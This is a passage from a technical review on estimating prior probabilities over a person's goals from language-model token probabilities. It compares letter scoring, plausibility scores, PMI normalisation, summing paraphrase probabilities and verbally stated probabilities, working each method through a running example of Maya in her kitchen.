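Scoring only the first token of each goal description takes little compute, but it can't distinguish descriptions that start with the same token. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores the movements that someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may want next. Pushing the stick up can mean "move forward", "move up", "pitch up" or "open gripper", and the first two both start with "move". The system compares the probabilities of the action names under GPT-4o and normally picks the most probable. If the arm has just performed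 that action, the system switches to the runner-up, provided its probability exceeds 0.2. This task is close to inferring a goal, but the rule uses only the top two candidates and a rough threshold, so it can tolerate errors in the probabilities that Bayes' rule would carry into the posterior.

### Reading the letter of an option

Ren and colleagues avoided the length problem by turning the choice into a multiple-choice question. For Maya, the prompt would list "A) make coffee, B) make tea, C) feed the cat, D) something else", ask which she wants to do, and request a single letter. Every goal is now one token long, whatever its description. The prior is

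p(g) = P(letter of g | x) / (sum of P(letter | x) over all the option letters)

If the next-token probabilities are 0.42 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.04 for D, they add up to 0.70, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.06. Applying softmax to the four log-probabilities produces the same numbers. Applying it to the four raw logits does too, because the logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant.

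If the option letters have a total probability of 0.70, the remaining 0.30 is on other tokens. Some of these may be variants of a letter, such as a lower-case "a" or one with a space in front, and their probability can be added to the matching goal. Others may be words like "She" or "It" that would start a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by the total gives a prior over the goals but hides the total, which takes no extra work to report alongside the prior. The ratios between letters are probably informative when the total is 0.70, but a total of 0.02 means the prior comes from the far tail of the distribution, and it is better to change the prompt until the model reliably answers with a letter.

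The wording of the question determines what the letter probabilities mean. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-TAMP, a system for robots that look for household objects. One of its prompts tells the model to predict the location of a toaster, with kitchen, bathroom, living room and garage as options A to D. The model has to return the letter of the most likely place, so the probabilities may reflect its confidence that "kitchen" is the right answer rather than the share of toasters kept in kitchens. For a goal prior, the question should be about a particular person on a particular morning. Even then, a model trained on many exam questions may treat it as having one correct option.

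Models may also prefer certain letters or positions regardless of the content of the options. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored D and E over A and B in prompts where E was always "an option not listed here". A similar bias would inflate the probability of "something else" in a goal prior and make the list of candidate goals look less complete than it is.

Order can also matter when the options aren't lettered. In *LAMPP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the steps of a task such as making pancakes, told it that the list was unordered, and scored each step's name as the next step. The model strongly favoured the order in which the prompt listed the steps. The researchers tried more than 20 prompts, with mixed results.

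The usual remedy for a model's bias toward option A is to ask again with the options in a different order and average the probabilities for each goal. Suppose coffee gets 0.80 as option A with tea as B, and 0.55 after they swap places. The average is 0.675. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a probability of 0.69. This cancels the bias exactly if the bias multiplies the odds of A by a constant, as it would if the model added a fixed amount to the logit for A.

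Testing every order of the goals is rarely necessary. Four goals have 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list one place at a time puts each goal in each position once, so four goals need only four prompts. "Something else" should rotate with the others. Each goal still has mostly the same neighbours after rotation, and trying a few random orders can show whether that matters.

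Averaging over option orders removes only the errors that change sign when the options move. If the model assigns too much probability to coffee in every position, the average will also be too high. The spread between orders is still a useful warning. If coffee's probability ranges from 0.55 to 0.80 depending on the order, the prior can't support fine distinctions between goals.

### Scoring "plausible" or "yes"

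The third format takes one goal at a time. After a description of the scene, the prompt reads "Maya wants to make coffee:" and one compares the probabilities of two possible next words:

s(g) = P("plausible") / (P("plausible") + P("implausible"))

A variant puts the goal in the prompt, as in "Does Maya want to make coffee?", and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The description's length no longer directly affects the score, because only the answer's probability is counted. There is no list of options, so their order can't affect the score either.

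| Goal | "plausible" | "implausible" | Score | Divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Make tea | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Feed the cat | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Polish the silver | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The scores add up to 3.13. Dividing each score by that total gives a nearly flat distribution, in which polishing the silver at 7 a.m. has a probability of 0.13. The individual scores are reasonable, since all three breakfast goals are plausible. But plausibility has a ceiling near one, so a goal that people have on half of all mornings can be barely more plausible than one they have on a fifth of them.

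Plausibility may also depend on things other than probability. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked four open-weight models to rate sentences like "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The TV probably works, but the socks have nothing to do with it. At similar conditional probabilities, Qwen 2.5 72B rated sentences whose first half supported the second about 30 points out of 100 higher than those with unrelated halves. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference unless the prompt included examples or asked it to reason first. When the prompts contained neither, asking for the sentence's probability instead of its acceptability shifted the ratings by only 3 to 6 points, so replacing "plausible" with "probable" may not help much. This evidence is indirect, because the models wrote out their ratings as numbers and the sentences were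 not about goals. But it suggests that a goal related to the prompt, such as feeding a cat that was just mentioned, could score higher than an equally common but unrelated one.

A model may also be biased towards "yes" for every goal. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for coffee, 0.2 for tea, 0.2 for the cat and 0.1 for everything else, and the bias multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. The scores become 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.31. Dividing by their total gives 0.38 for coffee and 0.15 for everything else. The normalised prior is too flat because the bias multiplied the odds rather than the probabilities.

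One can counter this bias by also asking whether Maya wants to do something *other* than make tea, then averaging the log-odds that the two answers imply for tea. With the same bias in both answers, tea gets 0.50 from the first question and 0.06 from the second, and the average recovers 0.20. This works only if the bias is equal for both questions, and the negation can itself confuse a model. If the four corrected answers still don't sum to one, they contain some other error.

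The format suits questions with independent answers. A kitchen can contain both a kettle and a toaster, so both can have a high probability. For goals that exclude each other, letters usually work better, because the prompt lists the alternatives and the model has to divide one distribution among them.

### How systems have used the scores

Li and colleagues' paper on LaMPP, short for "language models as probabilistic priors", is an early statement of that idea. They used GPT-3 to supply one factor in a probabilistic model and other software to handle the observations. In the navigation task, a simulated robot looks for an object in an unfamiliar home, using a map that names the rooms. GPT-3 scores statements such as "A bathroom has a toilet" as plausible or implausible. The robot goes to the room with the highest score, then combines that score with its object detector's confidence to decide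 whether it has found the object.

Li and colleagues did not normalise these scores over objects, because each one concerns a yes-or-no question. The robot found its target in 66.5% of cases, averaged over object types, compared with 52.1% when they replaced the scores with a uniform prior and changed nothing else. The success rate rose by 33 points over the original navigation software for television monitors, but did not rise for plants, which people keep in many rooms.

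To label objects in images, they did normalise the same kind of score, over all the object labels a room might contain. Recognition of shower curtains, which the vision software had almost always mistaken for window curtains, improved by 18.9 points on a measure of overlap with the correct region. The average over all 37 object types rose only from 47.8 to 48.3.

For the third task, splitting instructional videos into steps, Li and colleagues used the probability of each step's name after a prompt, as in the first format. They multiplied it by 10 and used the result as a parameter of a Dirichlet distribution, a prior over whole tables of probabilities. A larger multiplier means that more training data is needed to outweigh the language model's probabilities. With no data on the order of steps, the system found 45.7% of the correct steps, compared with 44.4% with a uniform prior. Li and colleagues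 suggest that the gain may be small because the language model is poor at ordering steps.

CoCo-TAMP uses letters to label the options. Kim and colleagues convert GPT-4o's scores for the options into probabilities with a softmax, which gives the robot its initial belief about which room and which surface hold the object. A Bayes filter then updates this belief by applying Bayes' rule after each observation. The planner assigns looking in a place a penalty of one over the belief that the object is there, so a place with a belief of 0.5 has a penalty of 2 and one with 0.05 has a penalty of 20. If the initial belief is badly wrong, the robot therefore looks in the wrong places first.

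In simulated homes with six rooms and twelve surfaces, the version with a uniform initial belief took on average 1,205 seconds longer than the best version, while the version that added only the language model's prior took 248 seconds longer. In the largest homes, with eight rooms and 32 surfaces, the differences were 3,018 and 1,925 seconds, each with a margin of error above 1,000 seconds. In most layouts, the best version also assumed that similar objects tend to be near each other.

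Kim and colleagues also tested having the language model do the updates as well as supply the prior. Starting from the same letter-based prior, this was slower than the Bayes filter with the similarity assumption in all six layouts, though by only 0.2 seconds in one. When they placed the objects at random, so that common sense was misleading, the Bayesian versions always finished, but those that left updating to the language model exceeded a limit of 100 new plans in three out of five trials. These results support taking only the prior from the model and updating it with Bayes' rule.

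KnowNo uses letters for a different kind of inference, working out what a person means by an ambiguous instruction. For example, a robot might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The probabilities of the options' letters then go into conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of options instead of a posterior.

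Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios with known correct answers and recorded the probability the model gave each correct answer. They used these probabilities to calculate a cut-off low enough for the correct option to pass at a chosen rate, such as 85%. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks. With Maya's letter probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.06, a cut-off of 0.25 would leave only coffee. A cut-off of 0.15 would also keep tea, so the robot would ask her.

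KnowNo's guarantee holds on average for new scenarios from the same source, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. Worse probabilities produce larger sets and more questions. In tests based on an office kitchen, KnowNo still reached its target with the biased GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. A system that puts the same letter probabilities into Bayes' rule has no such guarantee, so KnowNo's success is weak evidence that those probabilities would make a good prior. *LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by combining the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible.

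Some systems that infer people's goals use token probabilities for the likelihood in Bayes' rule rather than the prior. *MMToM-QA* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model's logits to estimate how likely a person's latest action is, given a possible goal and belief. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), a language model scores the instruction a person gives, while the goal prior is uniform. The evidence for using token probabilities as priors therefore comes mainly from predicting where objects are. The gains there were largest for objects with an obvious place, such as toilets, whose locations vary less than people's goals do.

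### Which models return log-probabilities

All three formats require access to the model's probabilities, which OpenAI has withdrawn for some of its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2, does not mention them.

The main obstacle to getting log-probabilities is reasoning, the text that many recent models generate before they answer. A contributor to the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that no OpenAI reasoning model has returned log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message developers get when they request log-probabilities from such a model.

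In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a report from January 2026, a developer got around this by setting the reasoning effort to "none", which let both models return log-probabilities. The list of log-probabilities came back empty when the request also required the answer in a fixed data format. GPT-5.6 still has the "none" setting, according to OpenAI's guide, so the workaround is worth testing there. GPT-6 Astra lacks the setting and, according to OpenAI's model guidance, so does GPT-6.1 Sol. A reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* says that Gemini did not yet return log-probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not cover Gemini's native interface.

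Even when log-probabilities are available, they may be incomplete. The developer in the January report requested only one token per position, which shows how confident the model was in its answer but not how likely the other options were. To get a prior, you need to request at least as many alternatives as there are letters, and preferably more, to catch variants and stray words. The contributor to the earlier thread claims that OpenAI masks probabilities for tokens outside the 20 most likely. If a letter isn't among the returned tokens, its probability is unknown but no higher than the lowest one shown, so it should get a small value instead of zero.

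Scoring whole descriptions is harder still, because these requests return probabilities for the text the model generated. Scoring "feed the cat" requires the probability of "the" after "feed", even if the model would have written something else. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, one can score any string and see the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Kim et al. and Tao et al. both used GPT-4o, which answers without first generating reasoning text.

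Even with access to their log-probabilities, reasoning models would not be easy to use here. Such a model usually settles on an answer in its reasoning before it writes a letter, and the letter's probability depends on that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning favors coffee in seven runs out of ten and tea in the other three, and the probability of coffee's letter is 0.98 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. A single run would give coffee either 0.98 or 0.02. Only an average over many runs, which would be about 0.69, reflects how the model divides its answers between the two.

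## Correcting for different wordings of the same goal

A token log-probability is for one wording of a goal, but a prior over goals requires the probability of the goal in any wording. The difference between the two varies because some goals have many common wordings and others have one that nearly everybody uses. The best-known correction divides each score by a baseline probability. This often helps a model pick the right answer to a question, but it also removes information necessary for a prior.

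### How wordings compete

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its name. Its main example is a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing and isn't an option. The probability left for "whirlpool bath" can then be lower than that of "puddle".

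Unusual wordings lose the most probability. When asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when the option "USA" was reworded as "U.S. of A."

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, put a number on the competition. If ℓ is an answer on the list and G(ℓ) is the set of all strings that mean the same as ℓ, including ℓ itself, the amount of competition is

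SFC = sum of [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)] over every answer ℓ on the list

For Maya, let the prompt x be "It is 7 a.m. and Maya walks into the kitchen. She wants to", and suppose the model gives these probabilities (all invented):

| Goal | Main wording | Other wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | "make coffee" 0.020 | "get some coffee" 0.011, "brew a pot of coffee" 0.005, "have a cup of coffee" 0.004 | 0.040 |
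| Make tea | "make tea" 0.015 | "have a cup of tea" 0.002, "brew some tea" 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Feed the cat | "feed the cat" 0.018 | "give the cat its breakfast" 0.001, "put food out for the cat" 0.001 | 0.020 |

If these were all the wordings, the amount of competition would be 0.020 + 0.003 + 0.002 = 0.025. This would not distort the prior if every goal lost the same proportion of its probability to other wordings. But "make coffee" has only half of its goal's probability, while "feed the cat" has nine-tenths. The main wordings alone give a prior of 0.38 for coffee, 0.28 for tea and 0.34 for the cat. Adding up all the wordings of each goal gives 0.51, 0.23 and 0.26.

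### Dividing by a baseline

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only one wording per answer. It divides the probability of the answer after the full prompt by its probability after a short neutral text, which they call the domain premise:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

The domain premise is usually the end of the prompt, such as "because" in "The bar closed because". A rare wording has a low probability after both the full prompt and the domain premise, so dividing the first probability by the second cancels the effect of its rarity. The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely the answer is after the full prompt than after the premise alone.

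They tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, using 16 sets of questions. Depending on the model, PMI had the best or joint-best accuracy on 63 to 87% of the sets. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 answered 33.2% correctly with raw probabilities, 43.8% with length averaging and 58.0% with PMI.

PMI was not consistently the best method on three of the datasets. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the largest model scored 53.5% with PMI and 77.2% with length averaging. Many of the wrong continuations are odd even without the passage, and dividing by the baseline removes this evidence against them. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, PMI scored 63.3% and raw probabilities 73.5%. Many of the right answers are stock phrases, so a high baseline probability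 was useful evidence, which PMI removed. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best method for some models was to ignore the question and pick the answer with the higher baseline.

To test whether competition between wordings explained the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions. They put each possible reason first and scored "the bar closed" after it, instead of scoring each reason after "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same string every time, so no wordings compete. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either reason.

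They concluded that competition was the main reason raw probabilities did badly. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Reversing the order raised the accuracy of raw probabilities for four of the eight models and lowered it for three, including the largest GPT-3, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences were also less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

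### When competition can change the top answer

Nobody can list every synonym of every answer, so the amount of competition is hard to calculate exactly. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the listed answers and treat the remainder as an upper limit. Competition can't change which answer comes first if

1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < P(first answer) − P(second answer)

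Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them, so "whirlpool bath" stays ahead even if all of the remainder belongs to synonyms of "puddle".

This helps little with a prior, which needs the right ratios between answers as well as the right top answer. The odds of whirlpool bath to puddle could be from 1.2 to 1.9, depending on which answer the remaining 0.10 of probability belongs to. For Maya, the limit rules out nothing, because her three main wordings have a total probability of only 0.053 and the first two differ by 0.002.

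Wiegreffe and colleagues checked how often the condition held on three question sets. For OPT 30B, a base model, it held for at most 2.2% of the questions they used from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, when the prompt contained only the question. Adding lettered options and one solved example raised this to 78%. With instruction-tuned models and two solved examples, competition could have changed the top answer in at most 5% of cases.

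Listing the options therefore removes most of the competition, but it didn't always make the answers more accurate. Across different numbers of solved examples and ways of presenting the options, the correlation between the probability on the listed answers and accuracy on MMLU was −0.84 for OPT 30B and for curie, a smaller GPT-3. It was close to +1 for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were both trained further after pretraining. This may be partly because showing the options mainly affects the probability on them, while accuracy depends more on the question. Showing the options without the question raised the average probability on them from 0 to 67%, but accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. Adding the question raised that probability by a further 3 points and accuracy by 12. For a goal prior, a high total probability on the listed goals shows that the model is using the expected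 strings, but is little evidence that it has divided the probability correctly between them.

Normalising scores with PMI raised accuracy whenever the prompt left out the options, but generally lowered it for the two strongest models when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend that users of base models leave out the options and normalise the scores, and that users of instruction-tuned models include lettered options and skip normalisation.

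### Results on newer models

Later tests suggest that PMI helps with some kinds of question but isn't a general improvement. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of scoring answer texts on 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, eight on CommonsenseQA and none on HellaSwag. The paper's proposed standard uses PMI on three question sets whose right answers often have unexpected wordings. Competition between wordings also matters less for strong models, because they do well when choosing among lettered options. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer texts.

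In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) studied which scores are most informative during training, using 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion. One of their criteria was how clearly the scores separate a trained model from random guessing. PMI beat other normalisations on this criterion in 66% of comparisons among the small models, but only 17% among the larger ones. They call the differences between the two groups suggestive because there were only three larger models.

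Scores also vary with the choice of baseline. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2024 guide to testing models, lists an empty string, a start-of-text token and a word such as "Answer:" as possible baselines. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that a neutral prompt without the list of options gave the wrong baseline for prompts with the list, because the model's preferences among the option strings changed with the number of options. In the same work, three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only about three times in five. For Maya, changing the baseline from "She wants to" to "In the morning she wants to" would probably raise the baseline for coffee and so lower its PMI score, even though the scene in her kitchen is the same.

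### Why PMI loses the base rate

All of these studies judge a score by how often it picks the right answer. A goal prior has a different purpose, and the formula for PMI shows why PMI suits that purpose poorly.

Write d for the neutral text "She wants to" and s for the scene, in which it is 7 a.m. and Maya walks into the kitchen. By Bayes' rule, for any wording y,

P(y | s, d) / P(y | d) = P(s | y, d) / P(s | d)

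The denominator on the right is the same for every goal. After normalisation, the PMI scores are therefore proportional to the likelihood P(s | y, d), the probability of the scene given the goal. Holtzman and colleagues use this identity to explain why PMI behaves like their reversed questions.

It helps to split the probability of a wording w into the probability of its goal g and the probability that someone with that goal would phrase it that way. The PMI ratio then becomes

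[P(g | s, d) / P(g | d)] × [P(w | g, s, d) / P(w | g, d)]

If people use the wording equally often with and without the scene, the second factor equals 1, so the wording's rarity cancels as intended. But the first factor divides the goal's probability in this scene by its probability in general, which also removes the goal's base rate. PMI therefore measures how many times more common the scene makes the goal. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these studies tested PMI on goal priors.

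To see the effect in Maya's case, suppose that after "She wants to" alone, the main wordings have probabilities of 0.004 for coffee, 0.003 for tea and 0.006 for the cat.

| Goal | Main wording | Prior | Sum over wordings | Prior | PMI ratio | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.020 | 0.38 | 0.040 | 0.51 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Make tea | 0.015 | 0.28 | 0.018 | 0.23 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Feed the cat | 0.018 | 0.34 | 0.020 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.23 |

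Coffee is more than twice as probable as tea when we add up the wordings, but PMI scores them equally because the scene makes each five times as likely. PMI can distort the prior much more when a goal is rare. Suppose "descale the kettle" has a probability of 0.00001 after the neutral text and 0.0002 after the scene, which gives it a PMI ratio of 20. If we add it to the list, it gets a prior of 0.61, even though it is a hundred times less likely than "make coffee".

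Multiplying each ratio by the goal's general probability, P(g | d), would restore the base rates. To get that probability from the model, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the goal's wordings after "She wants to". If the totals were 0.008 for coffee, 0.0036 for tea and 0.0067 for the cat, multiplying them by the ratios 5, 5 and 3 would give 0.040, 0.018 and 0.020, the sums already in the table. PMI therefore saves no work unless the base rates come from another source, such as records of what people did.

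Two of the studies nearly make the same point about questions and answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues observe that PMI artificially lowers the score of a "popular" answer, one that fits many questions. They also note that the ratios can exceed 1, as some of Maya's do, so they aren't probabilities.

In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters to predict text from right to left, which let them score each question given each answer. These models did better than left-to-right models on four of 11 sets of questions, including OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and much worse on others, such as HellaSwag. Leaving out the answers' prior probabilities gave the best results on all but two sets. The researchers write that the score should ideally include those priors, but suspect that surface-form competition makes them hard to estimate.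 They consider equal priors reasonable because people who write multiple-choice tests generally make every option plausible. Nobody chose Maya's candidate goals to be equally plausible, so equal priors would wrongly treat descaling the kettle as being as likely as making coffee.

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a similar drawback, because it assumes that all the goals are equally common before the model sees the scene. This, too, is an inference from how the method works. As Holtzman and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the answers' probabilities by weights and adds constants, both chosen so that a prompt with no content gives every answer the same score. The simplest way is to divide each goal's probability by its probability after that prompt. If the probabilities after that prompt were again 0.004, 0.003 and 0.006, the result would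 be the same 5, 5 and 3 as with PMI. Normalising both sets of probabilities first and only adding constants would give 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

The assumption is harmless if we leave the goals out of the calibration. With lettered options, we can replace the text of every option with "N/A" and record each letter's probability. Dividing the original scores by these probabilities reduces a bias toward the letter A without changing the base rate of coffee. If the goals' descriptions stay in the prompt, their base rates cancel as before. When records give the goals' general base rates, we can also choose the weights so that the empty prompt gives those rates instead of equal scores. If the rates were 0.4 for coffee, 0.2 for tea and 0.4 for the cat, Maya's ratios would give a prior of 0.48, 0.24 and 0.29.

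### Adding up the wordings

A correction that keeps the base rate is to score many wordings of each goal and add their probabilities:

P(g | x) ≈ sum of P(w | x) over the wordings w listed for g

Wiegreffe and colleagues define a competition-free choice this way, but warn that the full set of synonyms is rarely known. An incomplete set can still be useful if it contains the most probable wordings and leaves out a similar share for each goal.

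*Generating the wordings.* The most useful wordings are the ones the model itself is likely to write, since they hold most of the probability. Sampling continuations of the actual prompt is a good way to find them. Another way is to ask a model to rephrase each goal, though an unlikely phrase like "partake of her morning coffee" will add almost no probability. Every goal should get the same effort, because twenty wordings for coffee and three for the cat would raise coffee's share for reasons unrelated to Maya.

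Two wordings describe the same goal if, in the given scene, anyone who wants the first also wants the second, and vice versa. "Have a hot drink" fails this test for tea, because someone who wants a hot drink may not want tea. "Get some coffee" passes as a wording of "make coffee" in a kitchen, but not in a supermarket, where it usually means buying some. Even if a second model does the checking, the most probable wordings are worth checking by hand, because a mistake about "get some coffee" would move 0.011 of probability, over a quarter of coffee's total.

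When one wording of a goal begins with another, only the shorter one should stay on the list, because its probability already includes the longer one's. For example, the probability of "make tea" includes that of "make tea in the blue pot". Sometimes the longer string belongs to a different goal. "Make coffee cake" starts with "make coffee", so its probability should be subtracted from the total for making coffee.

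Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the probabilities of a set of strings sum to at most 1 if none of the strings begins with another. Strings that share an opening and differ at the next token are together no more probable than that opening, because the probabilities of different next tokens sum to at most 1. The strings can then be replaced with their opening, and the argument repeated until no two strings start with the same token. In their data, up to 24 of 1,140 MMLU questions had an answer that began with another answer, so this overlap is uncommon in tests. It is probably more common in lists of paraphrases, since adding a few words is an easy way to rephrase a goal.

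To estimate the probability of wordings that the list missed, one can sample complete continuations from the model at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens, and use the collapsing map to assign them to goals. Only continuations that express a listed goal in an unlisted wording are counted. Suppose that 1,000 samples contain 12 of these for coffee, 3 for tea and 15 for the cat. Adding 0.012, 0.003 and 0.015 to the earlier sums gives 0.052, 0.021 and 0.035. Normalizing these gives a prior of 0.48, 0.19 and 0.32.

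The goal of feeding the cat gains probability because the model has many ways to describe it, each with a small probability. The counts are noisy, and the count of 15 has a standard error of about 4. Adding the newly found wordings to the list lets us score them exactly, but we then need a new batch of samples to estimate the probability of the wordings still missing. The samples may also reveal other goals that the list should include, since Maya's three goals have a total probability of only 0.108 and most continuations are about something else.

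If the model doesn't return probabilities for chosen strings, one can sample answers and group them by meaning instead. Neither approach corrects the reporting bias in the training text.

### Scoring one fixed text under every goal

Competition also disappears if the model scores the same text every time and only the goal in the prompt changes. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GOOD that works like this. This version prompts the model to role-play as a person with a particular goal, then adds up the log-probabilities of what the user said. For example, if a user asks for something sweet, it compares how probable that sentence is from someone who wants cocoa and from someone who wants noodles. Longer goal descriptions get no direct length penalty, because the model never scores them.

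The result is P(utterance | goal), which is a likelihood, so Bayes' rule still needs a prior for each goal. The published rule includes this prior, P(g), but the published procedure only divides each likelihood by the total over the goals on the list. That equals the posterior only if all the goals have the same prior. The difference is easy to miss because the resulting numbers sum to one, as a posterior would.

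The wording of the goal can still have some effect, since it is part of the prompt. Ma and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, again using four rephrasings of each of the five options. They used each of the 20 rephrasings in turn as the person's goal and had the model score the original text of the correct option. The model succeeded if any rephrasing of that option produced the highest score. Llama 3 8B succeeded 94.4% of the time and Llama 3 70B 88.3%. Because the models scored the text of the right answer itself, the test mostly measures whether they can match an answer to its paraphrase. An ordinary remark is usually much less specific about the speaker's goal.

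The system also scores the utterance under an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays as a person without being told what the person wants. If this gives the highest score, none of the listed goals explains the utterance well, and the system proposes new ones. Including the Unspecified Goal lowered accuracy only slightly in the multiple-choice test, to 93.2% for the smaller model and 86.4% for the larger. Its score could also serve as the likelihood for a "something else" entry, which would still need a prior probability.

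Suppose Maya says that she needs something warm before work, and the model assigns this remark the same probability whether she wants coffee or tea, but a probability 30 times lower if she wants to feed the cat. With equal priors, coffee and tea each get a posterior probability of 0.49. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings in the table instead gives priors of 0.51 for coffee, 0.23 for tea and 0.26 for feeding the cat, and the posteriors become 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. The difference between coffee and tea comes entirely from the prior.

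## Asking the model to state probabilities

The simplest way to get a prior over goals from a language model is to ask for one. This works even when the model's token probabilities are unavailable, and because each number is for a whole goal, probability isn't split among different wordings of the same goal. But a stated probability is text that the model generates, so it can reflect how people usually write about probabilities as well as what they usually want in the given situation.

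### Five formats

Each prompt below follows the same description: "Maya lives alone with a cat. At 7 a.m. on a weekday she walks into her kitchen."

| Format | Prompt | Questions for n goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal at a time | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the first thing she wants is to make tea?" | n | Anything |
| Whole distribution | "Give a percentage for each of these: make coffee, make tea, feed the cat, something else. They must add up to 100. Return JSON." | 1 | 100, if the model follows the instruction |
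| Top few | "Name the three things she is most likely to want first, with a percentage for each." | 1 | At most 100, if the answer is coherent |
| Pairwise odds | "How many times as likely is she to want coffee first as tea?" | n − 1 | 1 by construction, after conversion |
| Words | "Is tea very unlikely, unlikely, possible, likely or very likely to be what she wants first?" | n, plus a conversion table | Anything |

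Like the "yes" and "plausible" scores, the one-goal format avoids effects of list order but doesn't show the model the alternatives. Asking for the whole distribution shows the model every goal in a single call. Many commercial interfaces let developers attach a schema, a machine-readable description of the answer's fields. A schema can make the model give every goal a number, but it can't make the numbers sum to 1, so the program must check the total and renormalise if necessary.

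In the top-few format, the model also proposes the candidates. If it answers with 55% for coffee, 20% for tea and 15% for the cat, the remaining 10% goes to "something else". Goals outside the top three get no individual probability, and the answers still need a collapsing map.

Pairwise odds give the ratios that Bayes' rule needs. Suppose the model answers that coffee is 2.5 times as likely as tea, 2.5 times as likely as the cat and 5 times as likely as anything else. Relative to coffee, the goals have weights of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Every comparison includes coffee, so all four probabilities depend heavily on how the model judges it. Asking about every pair can reveal contradictions, but takes 6 questions for four goals and 45 for ten.

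No format is clearly best in studies of question answering. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, reviews earlier work in which giving four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, improved GPT-4's calibration on two sets of questions but worsened it on a third. In another study, stating a whole distribution improved calibration on several question sets but worsened it for a small model on difficult mathematics.

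In any format, asking what share of people would have a goal is safer than asking how confident the model is. For example, the question could be "Of 100 people in Maya's situation, how many would want to make tea first?"

### Round numbers, extreme answers and list order

Jhang reviews earlier findings that models usually state their confidence as a multiple of 5, mostly between 80 and 100%. Rounding makes little difference to a goal with a probability of 52%, but a goal with a true share of 2% may get either 5% or 0%, and no later evidence can raise a probability of 0%. If ten such goals each get 5%, together they have half the total probability instead of a fifth. Asking for a number out of 1,000 people may help. It may also help to group the rare goals and divide the group's probability among them in a second question.

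Jhang cites a study in which 25 to 30 people rated each of 210 commonsense questions from 0 to 100. Their ratings were spread along the scale, while those of eight reasoning models tended towards the ends. An answer of 95% for coffee may therefore come from the way the model uses the scale. Jhang also reviews work in which models listed several candidate answers together and gave confidences that often added up to more than 100%.

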